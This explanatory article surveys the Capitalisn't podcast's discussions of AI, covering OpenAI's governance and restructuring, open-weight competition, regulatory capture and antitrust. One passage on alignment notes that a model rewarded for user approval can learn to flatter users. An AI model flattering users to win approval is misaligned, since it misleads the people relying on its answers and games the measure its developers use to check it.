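# Luigi Zingales and Bethany McLean on artificial intelligence: the Capitalisn't podcast episodes

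## The podcast, its hosts and its episodes on AI

The economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean host *Capitalisn't*, a podcast about how capitalism works in practice and how people subvert it. The Stigler Center for the Study of the Economy and the State, at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, produces the podcast. Since December 2023, the hosts have returned repeatedly to artificial intelligence, asking who will control it, whether governments can regulate it, what it will do to jobs, and whether the money going into it is a bubble.

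Zingales started *Capitalisn't* in 2017 with another economist, Kate Waldock, whom McLean later replaced. The University of Chicago Podcast Network had released 240 episodes of the show by May 2026, about one every two weeks, with a median length of 44 minutes. The total had reached 248 by August 2026. Only a small share of the episodes are about AI.

In an ordinary episode, the hosts interview a guest, often someone with a new book, for most of the running time, then discuss the interview between themselves once the guest has gone. That discussion is usually the best place to find out what they think, because during the interview they often press a view to see how the guest handles it. In Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, from November 2026, McLean asked the economic historian Joel Mokyr whether forecasts for AI would change if the technology were mainly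 a "regurgitator of already existing human knowledge". She added that she was "saying this as an if", so the line was not a statement of her own opinion of AI.

### The hosts

Zingales teaches finance at Booth. He made his academic reputation in corporate governance, the study of how investors keep some control over the people who run a company. In an early paper, he measured the value of control on the Milan stock exchange, where investors paid far more for shares with full voting rights than for shares without them. Later, he, Alexander Dyck and Adair Morse studied fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part, while investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission played a smaller one than their formal duties would suggest. Zingales still writes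 about corporate governance. In ProMarket, the Stigler Center's online publication, he and Roy Shapira suggested changes to a proposed standard that would make auditors do more to check whether companies comply with the law.

The work that bears most directly on AI is a 2017 essay, *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*. In it, Zingales argued that large firms can change the rules of a market, which standard economic theory takes as given. A firm with market power earns more than it would under competition, so it has money to spend on politics and a reason to spend it, since a new law could take those profits away. The influence it buys then protects its market power, and the process starts again. Zingales named this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. In December 2025, he made a version of the same argument to the writer Matthew Yglesias, saying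 that even an industry with efficient prices can grow big enough to capture its regulators. His examples, according to *Capitalisn't*'s account of the episode, were banking and tobacco.

Zingales is interested in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, partly as a governance case. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations and later raised very large sums from investors. When Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Zingales sided with Musk in ProMarket because of the economic principles he saw at stake.

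McLean often writes about large companies that investors misjudged. She was an analyst at Goldman Sachs before she joined *Fortune*, where she published "Is Enron Overpriced?" in March 2001. She argued that hardly anyone, including analysts who recommended the shares, could explain how the energy company made its money. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December, and she and Peter Elkind told the story in *The Smartest Guys in the Room*. Her later books cover the financial crisis of 2008 (with Joe Nocera), the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the American fracking boom, which for years depended more on cheap capital than on profits.

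In most of these stories the underlying business was real. Enron owned pipelines, and the shale wells produced oil and gas. Investors misjudged the price, or wrongly trusted what executives told them about the accounts. Someone with that background can think a technology works and still suspect the finances of the companies selling it, which is useful context for McLean's comments on AI.

### Large language models, Big Tech, capture and alignment

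When the hosts and their guests talk about AI, they mostly mean large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text to predict and produce text. In training, the model takes in part of a passage and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the correct continuation a higher probability. After a vast number of these steps, developers train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems. McLean's question to Mokyr was really about the first stage, since it uses existing text. Mokyr answered that much innovation consists of recombining existing ideas, and that people can only recombine ideas they know about.

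Big Tech means the largest US technology companies, chiefly Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The term excludes OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, but neither is independent of Big Tech. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. George Stigler, the University of Chicago economist for whom the Stigler Center is named, argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out or hold prices up. The few firms in the industry each gain enough from such a rule to pay for lobbyists, while their many customers each lose too little to organize against it. Sam Peltzman, the center's director emeritus, discussed this history with the hosts in March 2025, in an episode that ProMarket lists among the year's five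 most popular. The theory gives a reason for suspicion when a leading AI developer asks the government to license its own product, because smaller rivals may find the license harder to get.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. This is difficult because developers have to train the system on something they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. A model rewarded whenever users approve of its answers can learn to flatter them. Companies have long had a similar problem with managers. A bonus tied to the share price gives an executive a reason to prop it up, honestly or dishonestly, and much of corporate governance is meant to limit the resulting damage.

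### The episodes on AI

| Date | Guest | Main question, or the question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023; reissued with new discussion 13 February 2025 | Sendhil Mullainathan, economist | Can governments regulate AI at all? |
| 10 October 2024 | None (listeners' questions) | Does the adoption of AI mean that economics needs rethinking? |
| 17 April 2025 | Rose Chan Loui, specialist in nonprofit law | Should OpenAI serve profit or its founding purpose? |
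| 7 August 2025 | Sal Khan, head of Khan Academy | Where does AI help teaching, and who owns pupils' data? |
| 16 October 2025 | Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist | Do people overstate what AI will change, and is there a bubble? |
| 20 November 2025 | Tim Wu, legal scholar | How do platforms extract money, and will AI deepen users' dependence on them? |
| 4 December 2025 | Matthew Yglesias, writer | Has the campaign against monopolies lost its economic rigor? |
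| 11 December 2025 | Cory Doctorow, writer and activist | Why do online platforms get worse, and what is AI doing to work? |
| 12 March 2026 | Carl Frey, economist | Can technological progress stop, even with AI? |
| 28 May 2026 | Jimmy Wales, co-founder of Wikipedia | Can AI verify facts without people to correct it? |
| 4 June 2026 | Adam Winkler, legal scholar | Could an AI system become a legal person? |
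| 13 August 2026 | Daron Acemoglu, economist | Can liberal democracy recover while companies design AI to replace workers? |
| August or early September 2026 | Luis Garicano, economist | Which jobs are too messy for AI? |
| November 2026 | Joel Mokyr, economic historian | Will institutions let innovation continue? |

Up to the spring of 2025, the hosts mostly asked who governs AI and OpenAI. That autumn, in episodes with Narayanan and Doctorow, they turned to the investment boom and a possible bubble. In 2026 they spent more time on work and institutions. Frey warned in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that entrenched institutions can block new ideas and reverse progress. Garicano presented a theory of which work survives automation in *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*.

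Most of the guests are economists, lawyers and writers. Narayanan is the only one whose main field is computer science, and none represented a company that builds leading AI models. Khan comes closest, as a customer and partner of such companies. Listeners therefore get a good deal of expertise on firms, law and incentives, but rather little first-hand evidence of what the newest systems can do.

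Some of the dates need care, especially those of the Mullainathan episode. The February 2025 version combines a 2023 interview with remarks the hosts recorded more than a year later, after the industry had changed a great deal. The University of Chicago Podcast Network's introduction to the reissue mentions a $97.4 billion bid by Musk and other investors for control of OpenAI, and a fall in American technology shares after claims by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both happened after Mullainathan gave the interview. Zingales has also since retracted something he said about competition in AI, so quoting him without the year can attribute to him a view he no longer holds.

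The release dates of two 2026 episodes are slightly uncertain. The Garicano episode came out after 6 August and no later than 3 September. The transcript of the Mokyr episode is dated 10 November, but the audio may have come out earlier, because Booth sometimes posts its pages after the audio appears. For example, it filed *You Can't Buy Trust*, the Wales episode, under June 2026, though the podcast released it on 28 May.

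Winkler's episode was about the constitutional rights that American corporations have won over two centuries, and Zingales brought up AI. According to *Capitalisn't*'s summary, he described an "incredible trick" in which corporations insist that they are separate from their owners when the owners might take the blame, but claim to resemble people when they want to spend money on elections or escape a rule. Zingales, who studies corporate governance, then asked whether an AI system could also qualify as a legal person, and whether that would shield technology companies from blame. A company with limited liability already puts a legal entity between its owners and the people it harms, and a legally independent AI system could add another.

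In *Is Technological Progress Good For Everyone?*, Acemoglu discussed *Power and Progress*, his 2023 book with Simon Johnson on who gains from new technology. He returned in 2026 for *Can Liberalism Survive This Kind of Capitalism?* to discuss a newer book, on liberal democracy, in which AI is one of several causes of trouble.

AI also comes up briefly in episodes on other subjects. In an October 2025 episode about Japan's lost decades, the hosts and Takeo Hoshi discussed whether AI investment was leading the United States toward a bubble of its own. In January 2026, they and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, considered whether the AI boom had made investors less sensitive to political threats against the Federal Reserve. In the autumn of 2026, *Can Capitalism Serve the Common Good?*, with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, was mainly about reshaping markets, and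 *2026 Midterms* was mainly about candidates' economic platforms.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, does not seem to have had its own episode. No title from June 2024 to June 2025, or from August 2025 to August 2026, contains its name. The company came up briefly in the *Capitalisn't* conversation with Narayanan as an example of scale, because its market value, then $4.56 trillion, was far larger than that of failed dot-com companies such as Pets.com.

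### Schools, democracy and the politics of Silicon Valley

Four further conversations deal with AI in a single setting, or with the political power of technology companies in general.

Sal Khan runs Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers more than 10,000 instructional videos, mostly free, to over 170 million registered users. He appeared on the podcast in August 2025 to discuss *Brave New Words*, his book on AI in education. He advised schools to begin with the teaching and ask where AI complements it. A school may not need a chatbot if pencil and paper can solve the problem. He expected teachers to keep their jobs, with chatbots serving as tutors and assistants. Matt Lucky, who reviewed the book for ProMarket, called this vision optimistic.

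The harder part of the conversation was about data, because a company that runs a tutoring program learns what a child finds difficult and could make money from that knowledge. Khan proposed guardrails to prevent the sale of pupils' data and to keep the benefits from going mainly to privileged children. He has a stake in the issue, since Khan Academy works with technology companies and launched its own AI tutor in 2023 on an OpenAI model. In a February 2026 episode on betting apps, Zingales suggested a broader rule, that firms which collect sensitive data should owe a fiduciary duty, which requires a doctor or lawyer to use what a client tells them only in the client's interest. He was thinking of gamblers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to children who use tutoring programs.

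Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford, extended the argument to the state in September 2024. She contends that a "tech coup" is under way in democratic countries and is close to irreversible. Besides the largest companies, she points to small firms that sell spyware or facial recognition, which also acquire powers that used to belong to governments and weaken privacy and free speech as they do so.

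In an April 2025 episode without a guest, "Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?", the hosts asked why technology executives who had traditionally backed Democrats were moving toward Donald Trump. The simple explanation was lower taxes and friendlier regulation. The other was the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic philosophy whose best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, wants the state run like a company under a chief executive. Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have all cited its ideas, but that is weak evidence that they share Yarvin's program, and a tax cut can sway an executive who has never read him. The episode was the podcast's third most popular of 2025, one place ahead of Narayanan's.

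The historian Quinn Slobodian offered a different account in May 2026, when he discussed *Muskism*, his book with Ben Tarnoff. The title plays on "Fordism", the twentieth-century arrangement in which mass production and mass consumption helped to reconcile capitalism with democracy. Slobodian thinks Silicon Valley's billionaires want the government as a dependent client, although people commonly describe them as libertarians who want it to leave them alone. In his account, private companies take over critical public functions, voters have no say in how the companies perform them, and the state can no longer manage without its suppliers. He also sees parallels with China's economic model, and he attributes America's weakness to its failure to discipline capital, while others blame too much regulation. His account is close to the circle that Zingales described in 2017, except that Zingales's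 firms use political influence to protect their profits, while Slobodian's gain their hold over the state by doing its work.

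## Whether a few companies control AI

The hosts first argued about who controls AI in the episode *Who Controls AI?*, released on 21 December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. Their guest was Sendhil Mullainathan, then Zingales's colleague at Chicago and now at MIT. Mullainathan thought the events at OpenAI had misled people into seeing AI as an industry dominated by one firm or a few, when in his view it was "a free-for-all".

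### The argument of 2023

Mullainathan said that governments were trying to regulate something without understanding its shape or being able to foresee how it would evolve, and he asked the hosts for a historical precedent. Zingales cited an experiment on their own campus, the University of Chicago, where Enrico Fermi ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. Fermi ran it in a squash court under the football stadium, in what was then the second-largest city in the United States. According to Zingales, neither the city nor the federal government had any idea of the risk Fermi was taking. He said the nuclear work differed from AI in that the government financed and backed it, and that the war gave the people doing it a stronger sense of responsibility to the nation.

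Mullainathan liked the comparison but thought it made AI look harder to control, because enriching uranium is expensive while the cost of training a large language model was falling. He considered training budgets from $100,000 to $50 million and said that even $50 million was not a lot of money. He suggested imagining nuclear research if anyone could buy and enrich uranium for $10,000. He also said that language models have an enormous range of uses, whereas a bomb does its damage in one place, where everyone can see it. A dictatorship, for example, could have a model read everything its citizens write and pick out the people to arrest.

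He based his view of the market on those falling costs. He said open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were already very good. In his view, they seemed further behind than they were because OpenAI had put extra work into making ChatGPT look good to the average user. The leading companies also had a strong financial interest in appearing indispensable, so he discounted their accounts of their own lead. If laboratories in China or Iran could download a capable model, perfect conduct at OpenAI would not stop anybody else. He had only a short record to go on. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* identifies Meta's Llama 2, from mid-2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier.

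Zingales accepted that OpenAI was not a monopolist, but he called the industry "an oligopoly of a few people" with a disproportionate influence on the future of humankind. He argued that in a perfectly competitive market, OpenAI would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft and could have stayed a nonprofit. It could also have hired replacements when most of its employees threatened to follow Altman out of the company.

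Neither test settles whether a few companies control AI, because both measure it against perfect competition, in which no firm has any power over prices. Many industries fall short of that without being oligopolies. Hotels also need a lot of capital, for example, yet travelers in most cities can choose among dozens. The need for capital is a barrier to entry only when new firms cannot raise the money. The threatened walkout shows that skilled researchers were scarce, but also that OpenAI could not stop them from leaving and taking their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees had already founded Anthropic in 2021.

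California does not enforce noncompete agreements, which bar employees from leaving for a rival. Zingales said the economist Oliver Hart thought, for that reason, that the crisis would have gone very differently in Washington State, where Microsoft is based. Zingales conceded that this freedom to leave made the problem Mullainathan described much worse. Mullainathan, in turn, conceded that the best argument for an oligopoly was that OpenAI had training data that other companies would never have.

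### The retraction, and McLean's doubts

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek said that its model matched OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. The hosts reissued the interview the next month with a new discussion, which Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025) transcribes. "I think he was right, and I was wrong," Zingales said of Mullainathan's view of barriers to entry, which DeepSeek's success had shown to be low. He also cited Mistral, a French company that, as he understood it, had cut its costs dramatically by using OpenAI's models to train its own.

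McLean had listened to the interview again and also decided that Zingales had been wrong, but she was not sure what DeepSeek had proved. If DeepSeek and Mistral depended on OpenAI's advances, they might be fast followers, firms that catch up cheaply by building on a leader's results but never overtake it. She asked whether they could leapfrog OpenAI or only match it.

Zingales replied that even the second possibility mattered a great deal. He said that if copying is easy and a government regulates American AI, Europe, China or India will soon supply a substitute. McLean added that a much cheaper model one step behind OpenAI's would change pricing across the industry. Zingales agreed, and contrasted AI with internet search, where Microsoft's Bing never managed to copy Google closely.

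McLean's other doubt was about capital spending, meaning money for data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment. The large technology companies had just announced budgets about double what the market expected, and she would have expected those budgets to fall if DeepSeek had shown how to build models cheaply. Zingales responded by asking whether firms invest in the hope of future profits or out of fear of losing the profits they have, a question he traced to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He suggested that leading firms spend more to stay ahead as rivals catch up. McLean objected, and they did not settle the question. She thought his explanation worked only if the money was going into building better models, but she believed most of it came from companies that were using AI, whose costs should fall if models became cheaper.

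### Copying and leading in late 2026

Open-weight models have stayed close behind the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. An earlier estimate on the same index was three months.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. The private figure probably deserves more weight, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The comparison also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released the model that changed Zingales's mind, so he may have retracted his earlier view when the evidence against it looked strongest. By contrast,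 *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on a different index, shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months in December 2024 and narrowing since. Even on that tracker, the gap has never been smaller than 2.2 months, and no open model has passed the best closed one.

It is harder to establish how much the followers depend on the leaders. One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Zingales's account of Mistral describes distillation, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in early 2025. In April 2025, McLean said that, to the best of her understanding, DeepSeek had reached its position by drawing heavily on OpenAI's work. Neither host had evidence of how far the two companies would have come without distillation.

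McLean's question therefore has a fairly clear test, although nobody has been able to run it. If American companies managed to block distillation and the Chinese lag stayed at three or four months, that would show that Chinese developers could advance by themselves. If the lag grew to a year or more, they would look like fast followers. A simpler sign of real competition would be an open-weight model, or one from a new company, that beat every other model on the market when it came out.

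For now, the open-weight developers are better described as fast followers, and the frontier still looks like an oligopoly, though one with a lot of rivalry. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and far more of open ones. It describes the open developers as in "perpetual catch-up", because the closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible and many customers still pay for the best. The cost of joining the leaders has also risen. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in new funding, more than nine times the Microsoft investment that Zingales had seen as evidence of oligopoly. Mullainathan was right that reproducing last year's model gets cheaper, but Zingales's original description still fits the companies developing new frontier models, and he gave up more of it in February 2025 than he needed to.

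Both men said that a lagging model can still matter for regulation. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. A rule covering only the leading American companies would not have prevented that.

That funding round fits what Zingales expected. More than a year after DeepSeek's cheap model appeared, OpenAI was raising money on a far larger scale, and it called lasting access to computing power the strategic advantage. But neither one company's funding nor Big Tech's budgets can show that fear of rivals is causing the spending. Big Tech companies build models, use them in their own products and rent computing power to others, so their totals mix the two kinds of spending that McLean wanted to distinguish. Cheaper models could also increase total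 spending without a race, an explanation neither host raised. If the cost of a task halves and customers then buy three times as many, the total bill rises by half.

### A charity with a duty to humanity

Who runs OpenAI matters more because only a handful of companies can build a frontier model. OpenAI had an unusual form of governance. Its charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a nonprofit board was supposed to enforce that duty. In November 2023, the board fired Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman came back, and new directors replaced the old ones. Zingales told Mullainathan that the episode had left him "very humble" about corporate governance.

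McLean asked whether nonprofit status fixes anything, given how many motives people can have besides profit. Mullainathan shared her doubt. He said everyone at least agrees on what profit is, whereas calling an organization a nonprofit hides people's disagreement about what is good for society and lets whoever runs it decide.

Zingales thought Mullainathan was exaggerating. He said people disagree over social issues, but few would defend harming girls' mental health or endangering minorities in Myanmar, and from what he had read, Facebook had ignored both while it maximized engagement. Mullainathan asked whether Facebook should then ban photographs of very thin people in bikinis if research linked them to eating disorders. Zingales granted that putting a principle into practice is hard, but his complaint was that Facebook had given the harm no weight at all, not that it had balanced harm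 and profit poorly.

They agreed that public representatives on company boards might help, which raised the question of who would choose them. Zingales mentioned citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people deliberate on an issue. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale and an earlier guest on the podcast, favors them. Mullainathan loved the idea. He imagined groups of citizens voting on specific design choices, and suggested trying the method in an ordinary sector such as utilities. Neither man explained how an assembly would make a company obey. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and still lost to employees who could quit, so an assembly with less authority would probably fare worse.

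### Turning the charity into a company

By April 2025, OpenAI wanted to change its structure. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, explained the plan in the Capitalisn't episode *Profit or Purpose?*. Since 2019, a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit had raised money from investors. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Under the new plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may consider goals other than its shareholders' returns. Chan Loui said "It's good PR" when McLean asked what such an aspiration means in practice.

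The more important change was that the nonprofit would lose control. Chan Loui expected it to become a typical corporate foundation that gave grants for health, education and science, with no say over how OpenAI developed AI. Zingales asked why investors who could already make 100 times their money needed control as well. He reasoned that the nonprofit's control would reduce their profits only when it blocked something profitable but bad for humanity, which is the purpose of that control. Chan Loui agreed. The argument is strong, but investors who had watched a board dismiss a successful chief executive without warning could reasonably fear erratic decisions as well as principled ones, and pay less for their shares as a result.

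McLean, to her own surprise, defended OpenAI. She argued that its founders had believed they were far enough ahead to set the moral terms for everyone, but had lost that position. If OpenAI shut down for the sake of its purpose, others would carry on and the closure would be "a blip". Becoming an ordinary company might at least preserve some influence. Mullainathan had said something close to this in 2023. Zingales could not easily dispute it, because he had conceded the point about competition two months earlier. He relied on the charter, saying that a nonprofit should not care about losing its valuation. He also raised the argument that America must get there before China, and answered that the Chinese were part of humanity too.

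Enforcement was the weak point. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can remove directors who neglect a charity's purpose. Zingales pressed Chan Loui on what else could happen to a director. She said insurance would probably cover most penalties, and he summed it up as "basically nothing". He thought early employees might have a better claim than Musk. Chan Loui had said that nine of the first ten researchers offered jobs accepted well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, because of the mission, and Zingales considered that close to a contract. Chan Loui preferred giving the nonprofit extra votes on safety, so that it could stop something dangerous even as a minority shareholder.

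After she left, the hosts disagreed about how much the case mattered. Zingales said that if OpenAI could ignore its purpose, all corporate charters would be "just pieces of paper". McLean, playing devil's advocate, replied that a charity holding hundreds of billions of dollars is a one-in-a-million case and sets no precedent.

### Musk's bid as a floor

Altman refused the $97.4 billion bid that Musk's group made in February 2025, but Zingales thought the offer was useful even if it failed. A charity that hands over its assets to a for-profit company has to receive what they are worth. Nobody knew what OpenAI's nonprofit was worth, and an outside offer provided a figure. Directors who accepted less would have to show either that the bid was not serious or that it would harm the mission. Musk had therefore made the conversion more expensive for Altman. Zingales gave the amount as $94 billion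 in February and was still unsure of it in April, but his reasoning does not depend on the exact number.

The $97.4 billion offer was for control of OpenAI, and buyers usually pay extra for control, so a charity that kept its votes could fairly accept less for the rest. A minimum set in dollars also becomes easier to meet as the company's value rises. The offer was about 32 percent of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in April 2025, but would have been less than 20 percent of a $500 billion valuation.

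McLean was delighted by the bid but wondered whether Musk meant it or only wanted to hurt a competitor. She said it might not matter because Musk was lucky. In her account, he had set out to buy Twitter as a joke, had to go through with it, and ended up with enormous political influence. Zingales thought instead that Musk knew what power Twitter would bring and paid for it, and that he tried to withdraw to get a lower price.

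On 20 March 2026, a jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's investors with posts in May 2022 that cast doubt on the purchase because of fake accounts. Judge Charles Breyer upheld most of the verdict in July. He wrote that a jury could conclude Musk "had a motive to get out of the existing deal" and used the fake accounts as a pretext, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). This supports McLean's main point because it suggests Musk did want to leave. The investors argued that he wanted either to withdraw or to renegotiate, so Zingales's version is still possible, but if it was a bargaining tactic it failed, because Musk paid the original $54.20 a share. Reuters's *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026) reports that he has appealed. Neither ruling shows whether he foresaw the political power.

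### How the conversion and the lawsuit ended

In May 2025, OpenAI gave up the plan to end nonprofit control, and that October it completed a different restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation. OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that it made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general. The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft received about 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

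A tax filing has since shown that the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, about $167 billion altogether, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This total is 1.7 times Musk's bid, and the foundation also kept control. However, its 26 percent share of the company is below the 32 percent that the bid represented in April 2025, though the additional share rights close most of the gap. The foundation also gave up its claim to all profits above the old cap, which could have been worth nothing or a great deal.

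Zingales had told McLean that the money would be available for public charity, but most of it is on paper. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and in March 2026 pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, about 0.6 percent of its holdings. Critics also doubt that the foundation is independent of the company it controls. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The same doubt applied to the board that gave way in 2023 despite its formal control of the company.

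No court has decided the question that Zingales cared about in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is whether a charity's stated purpose can bind it when this much money is at stake. After a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and on 18 May 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had maintained that nobody ever promised to keep it a nonprofit, but the jurors answered only questions about the three-year time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Zingales had put more hope in the attorneys general than in Musk. He wanted them to remove directors and fine them, and they did neither,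 but the nonprofit still has the legal power to overrule the company.

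## Regulation, misinformation and the political power of Big Tech

In Capitalisn't's *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?* (2025), which the hosts recorded a few days after OpenAI's October restructuring deal, Zingales disagreed with their guest about how much a company's structure matters. The guest, Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had worked on competition policy in the Biden White House, argued that Google's founders meant well but never built their intentions into the company's structure, and that structure matters more than intentions in the long run. Zingales answered that OpenAI had the right structure and that it made no difference once enough money was at stake. As he understood it, the company had lobbied hard enough to get its restructuring approved, which he called "obscene". He gave no evidence for this and did not mention that the nonprofit had kept control, but he generally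 expects rich companies to prevail over their regulators.

### How economic power becomes political power

In the podcast's 2017 pilot, as ProMarket recounts, Zingales worried about a powerful businessman who might become president, because business power combined with government power "becomes absolute power". He applied the idea to whole industries in the 2025 Capitalisn't episode *Why Matthew Yglesias Is Skeptical Of Anti-Monopoly Policies*. Cigarettes kill people, he said, and a concentrated tobacco industry makes that worse because it can buy influence. Philip Morris sponsored the arts, and one of its directors, Lewis Powell, went on to the Supreme Court. Winemakers also sell something unhealthy, but Zingales thought there were too many of them to have much political power.

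Yglesias did not think it was obvious that concentration brings power. The United States taxes beer more heavily than wine, although fewer companies make beer. Car dealers are very influential in Congress because every district has some.

After Yglesias left, Zingales explained the argument more fully, crediting it to the economist Mancur Olson. Lobbying benefits every firm in an industry, so a small firm would rather let others pay for it. Suppose $1 million of lobbying wins a rule worth $20 million to an industry. If the industry has 100 equal firms, each gains $200,000 and none will pay for the lobbying alone, but if it has four, each gains $5 million and any of them would pay. This holds whether or not the industry charges its customers fair prices.

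Zingales added that honest legislators, who cannot be experts on everything, learn from hearing companies disagree, whereas a consolidated industry can send them a single position paper. He recalled Senator Chuck Grassley saying that the banks had steamrolled him over bankruptcy reform in the early 2000s, after years of mergers. McLean thought the car dealers were a weak counterexample, since they are separate businesses that all want the same thing. Zingales granted that an industry with many voters can be powerful without being concentrated, and limited his claim to comparisons between industries with equal numbers of voters. In research he presented in the episode *Antitrust-Isn't*, he and his co-authors attribute the decline of American antitrust enforcement to special interests and largely absolve the Chicago School of economics.

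Yglesias was more convincing about what breaking up companies would achieve. He worries about the hours his family loses to short videos, and TikTok's arrival as a competitor to YouTube and Facebook did not reassure him. He complained that with YouTube "the product is too good". More competition could produce something even harder to stop watching, so he preferred direct rules, such as the content rules governments once wrote for television. He also thought the anti-monopoly movement had become careless about economics. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, had reportedly considered a cap on stadium beer prices in New York. Yglesias pointed out that expensive beer gives a stadium a reason to fill its seats, so a cap would push up ticket prices.

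Zingales replied that a monopolist can also harm people by making its product worse, for instance by taking more of their data, which it then uses to find their weaknesses. McLean said that Yglesias had convinced her "more than a little bit", though she still wanted stronger antitrust enforcement. Zingales said he was convinced "not at all". To him, Yglesias sounded like colleagues who consult for Big Tech and welcome every remedy except antitrust. That remark is about motives and doesn't answer the point about YouTube. But even if a breakup did nothing about teenagers' screen time, it could still weaken a company's influence over Congress, which is the effect Zingales cares about most.

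### Opening up the platforms

Zingales's preferred remedy is interoperability, a requirement that competing systems work together. Phone companies already do this, so he can call McLean without knowing whether she uses Verizon or AT&T. If Facebook and X had to connect to rivals in the same way, people could leave without losing contact with their friends, and the government would not have to set prices.

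Wu sympathized but had practical doubts from his time in government. Regulators need a natural place to divide a company, as they had between local and long-distance telephone service, and the company has a strong incentive to sabotage the connection between the parts. Zingales had seen that happen as a director of an Italian telecom company. He proposed structural separation, which puts the network under a different owner from the businesses that use it. Wu agreed, and recalled that American officials had repeatedly pushed AT&T out of other industries, including broadcasting and computing. When Zingales asked why they no longer dared, Wu said, "Because they're cowards." Wu was more hesitant about regulating platforms as utilities, because the government would have to set prices and might make the monopoly permanent.

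Doctorow said in the Capitalisn't episode *How to Stop "Ensh*ttification" Before It Kills the Internet* (2025) that a 1998 American law forbids people to break a digital lock even for a legal purpose, such as using another company's ink in their own printer. Without that law, rivals could build their own connections and would depend less on the cooperation that Wu doubted. Zingales called interoperability "the best solution", partly because he thought a technical standard offered little scope for regulatory capture. That may be optimistic, since the largest companies can send the most engineers to the meetings where the standard is written.

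Wu connected all this to AI through the government's antitrust case against Google. AI could replace the search engine, and he thought the most important question was whether the case would stop Google from forcing its model, Gemini, on everyone who uses its other products.

Zingales liked what the Biden administration's antitrust officials had tried to do, but he thought they had fought badly. He said the Democrats were divided and could not pass a law, which made the campaign "a guerrilla tactic against the strongest army in the world". He concluded that reform needs a president with a strong agenda. McLean disliked the strongman overtones of that idea, but by the end of the discussion she wondered whether a leader who only conciliates can get much done.

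### Liability for the user

In February 2025, Zingales said AI rules should decide who pays for harm, manage the speed at which AI displaces workers, and solve alignment. He had a worked-out proposal only for liability, which he took from Mullainathan's 2023 interview. According to Chicago Booth Review's transcript, Mullainathan wanted to hold the user of an algorithm responsible rather than regulate the algorithm itself. If a hospital offers medical advice through a chatbot, it should be liable for bad advice just as it would be for a nurse's mistake. No one would have a safe harbor by default, but the government could grant one for a good reason, such as letting people without access to a doctor have software read their X-rays, and then monitor whether it did more harm than good.

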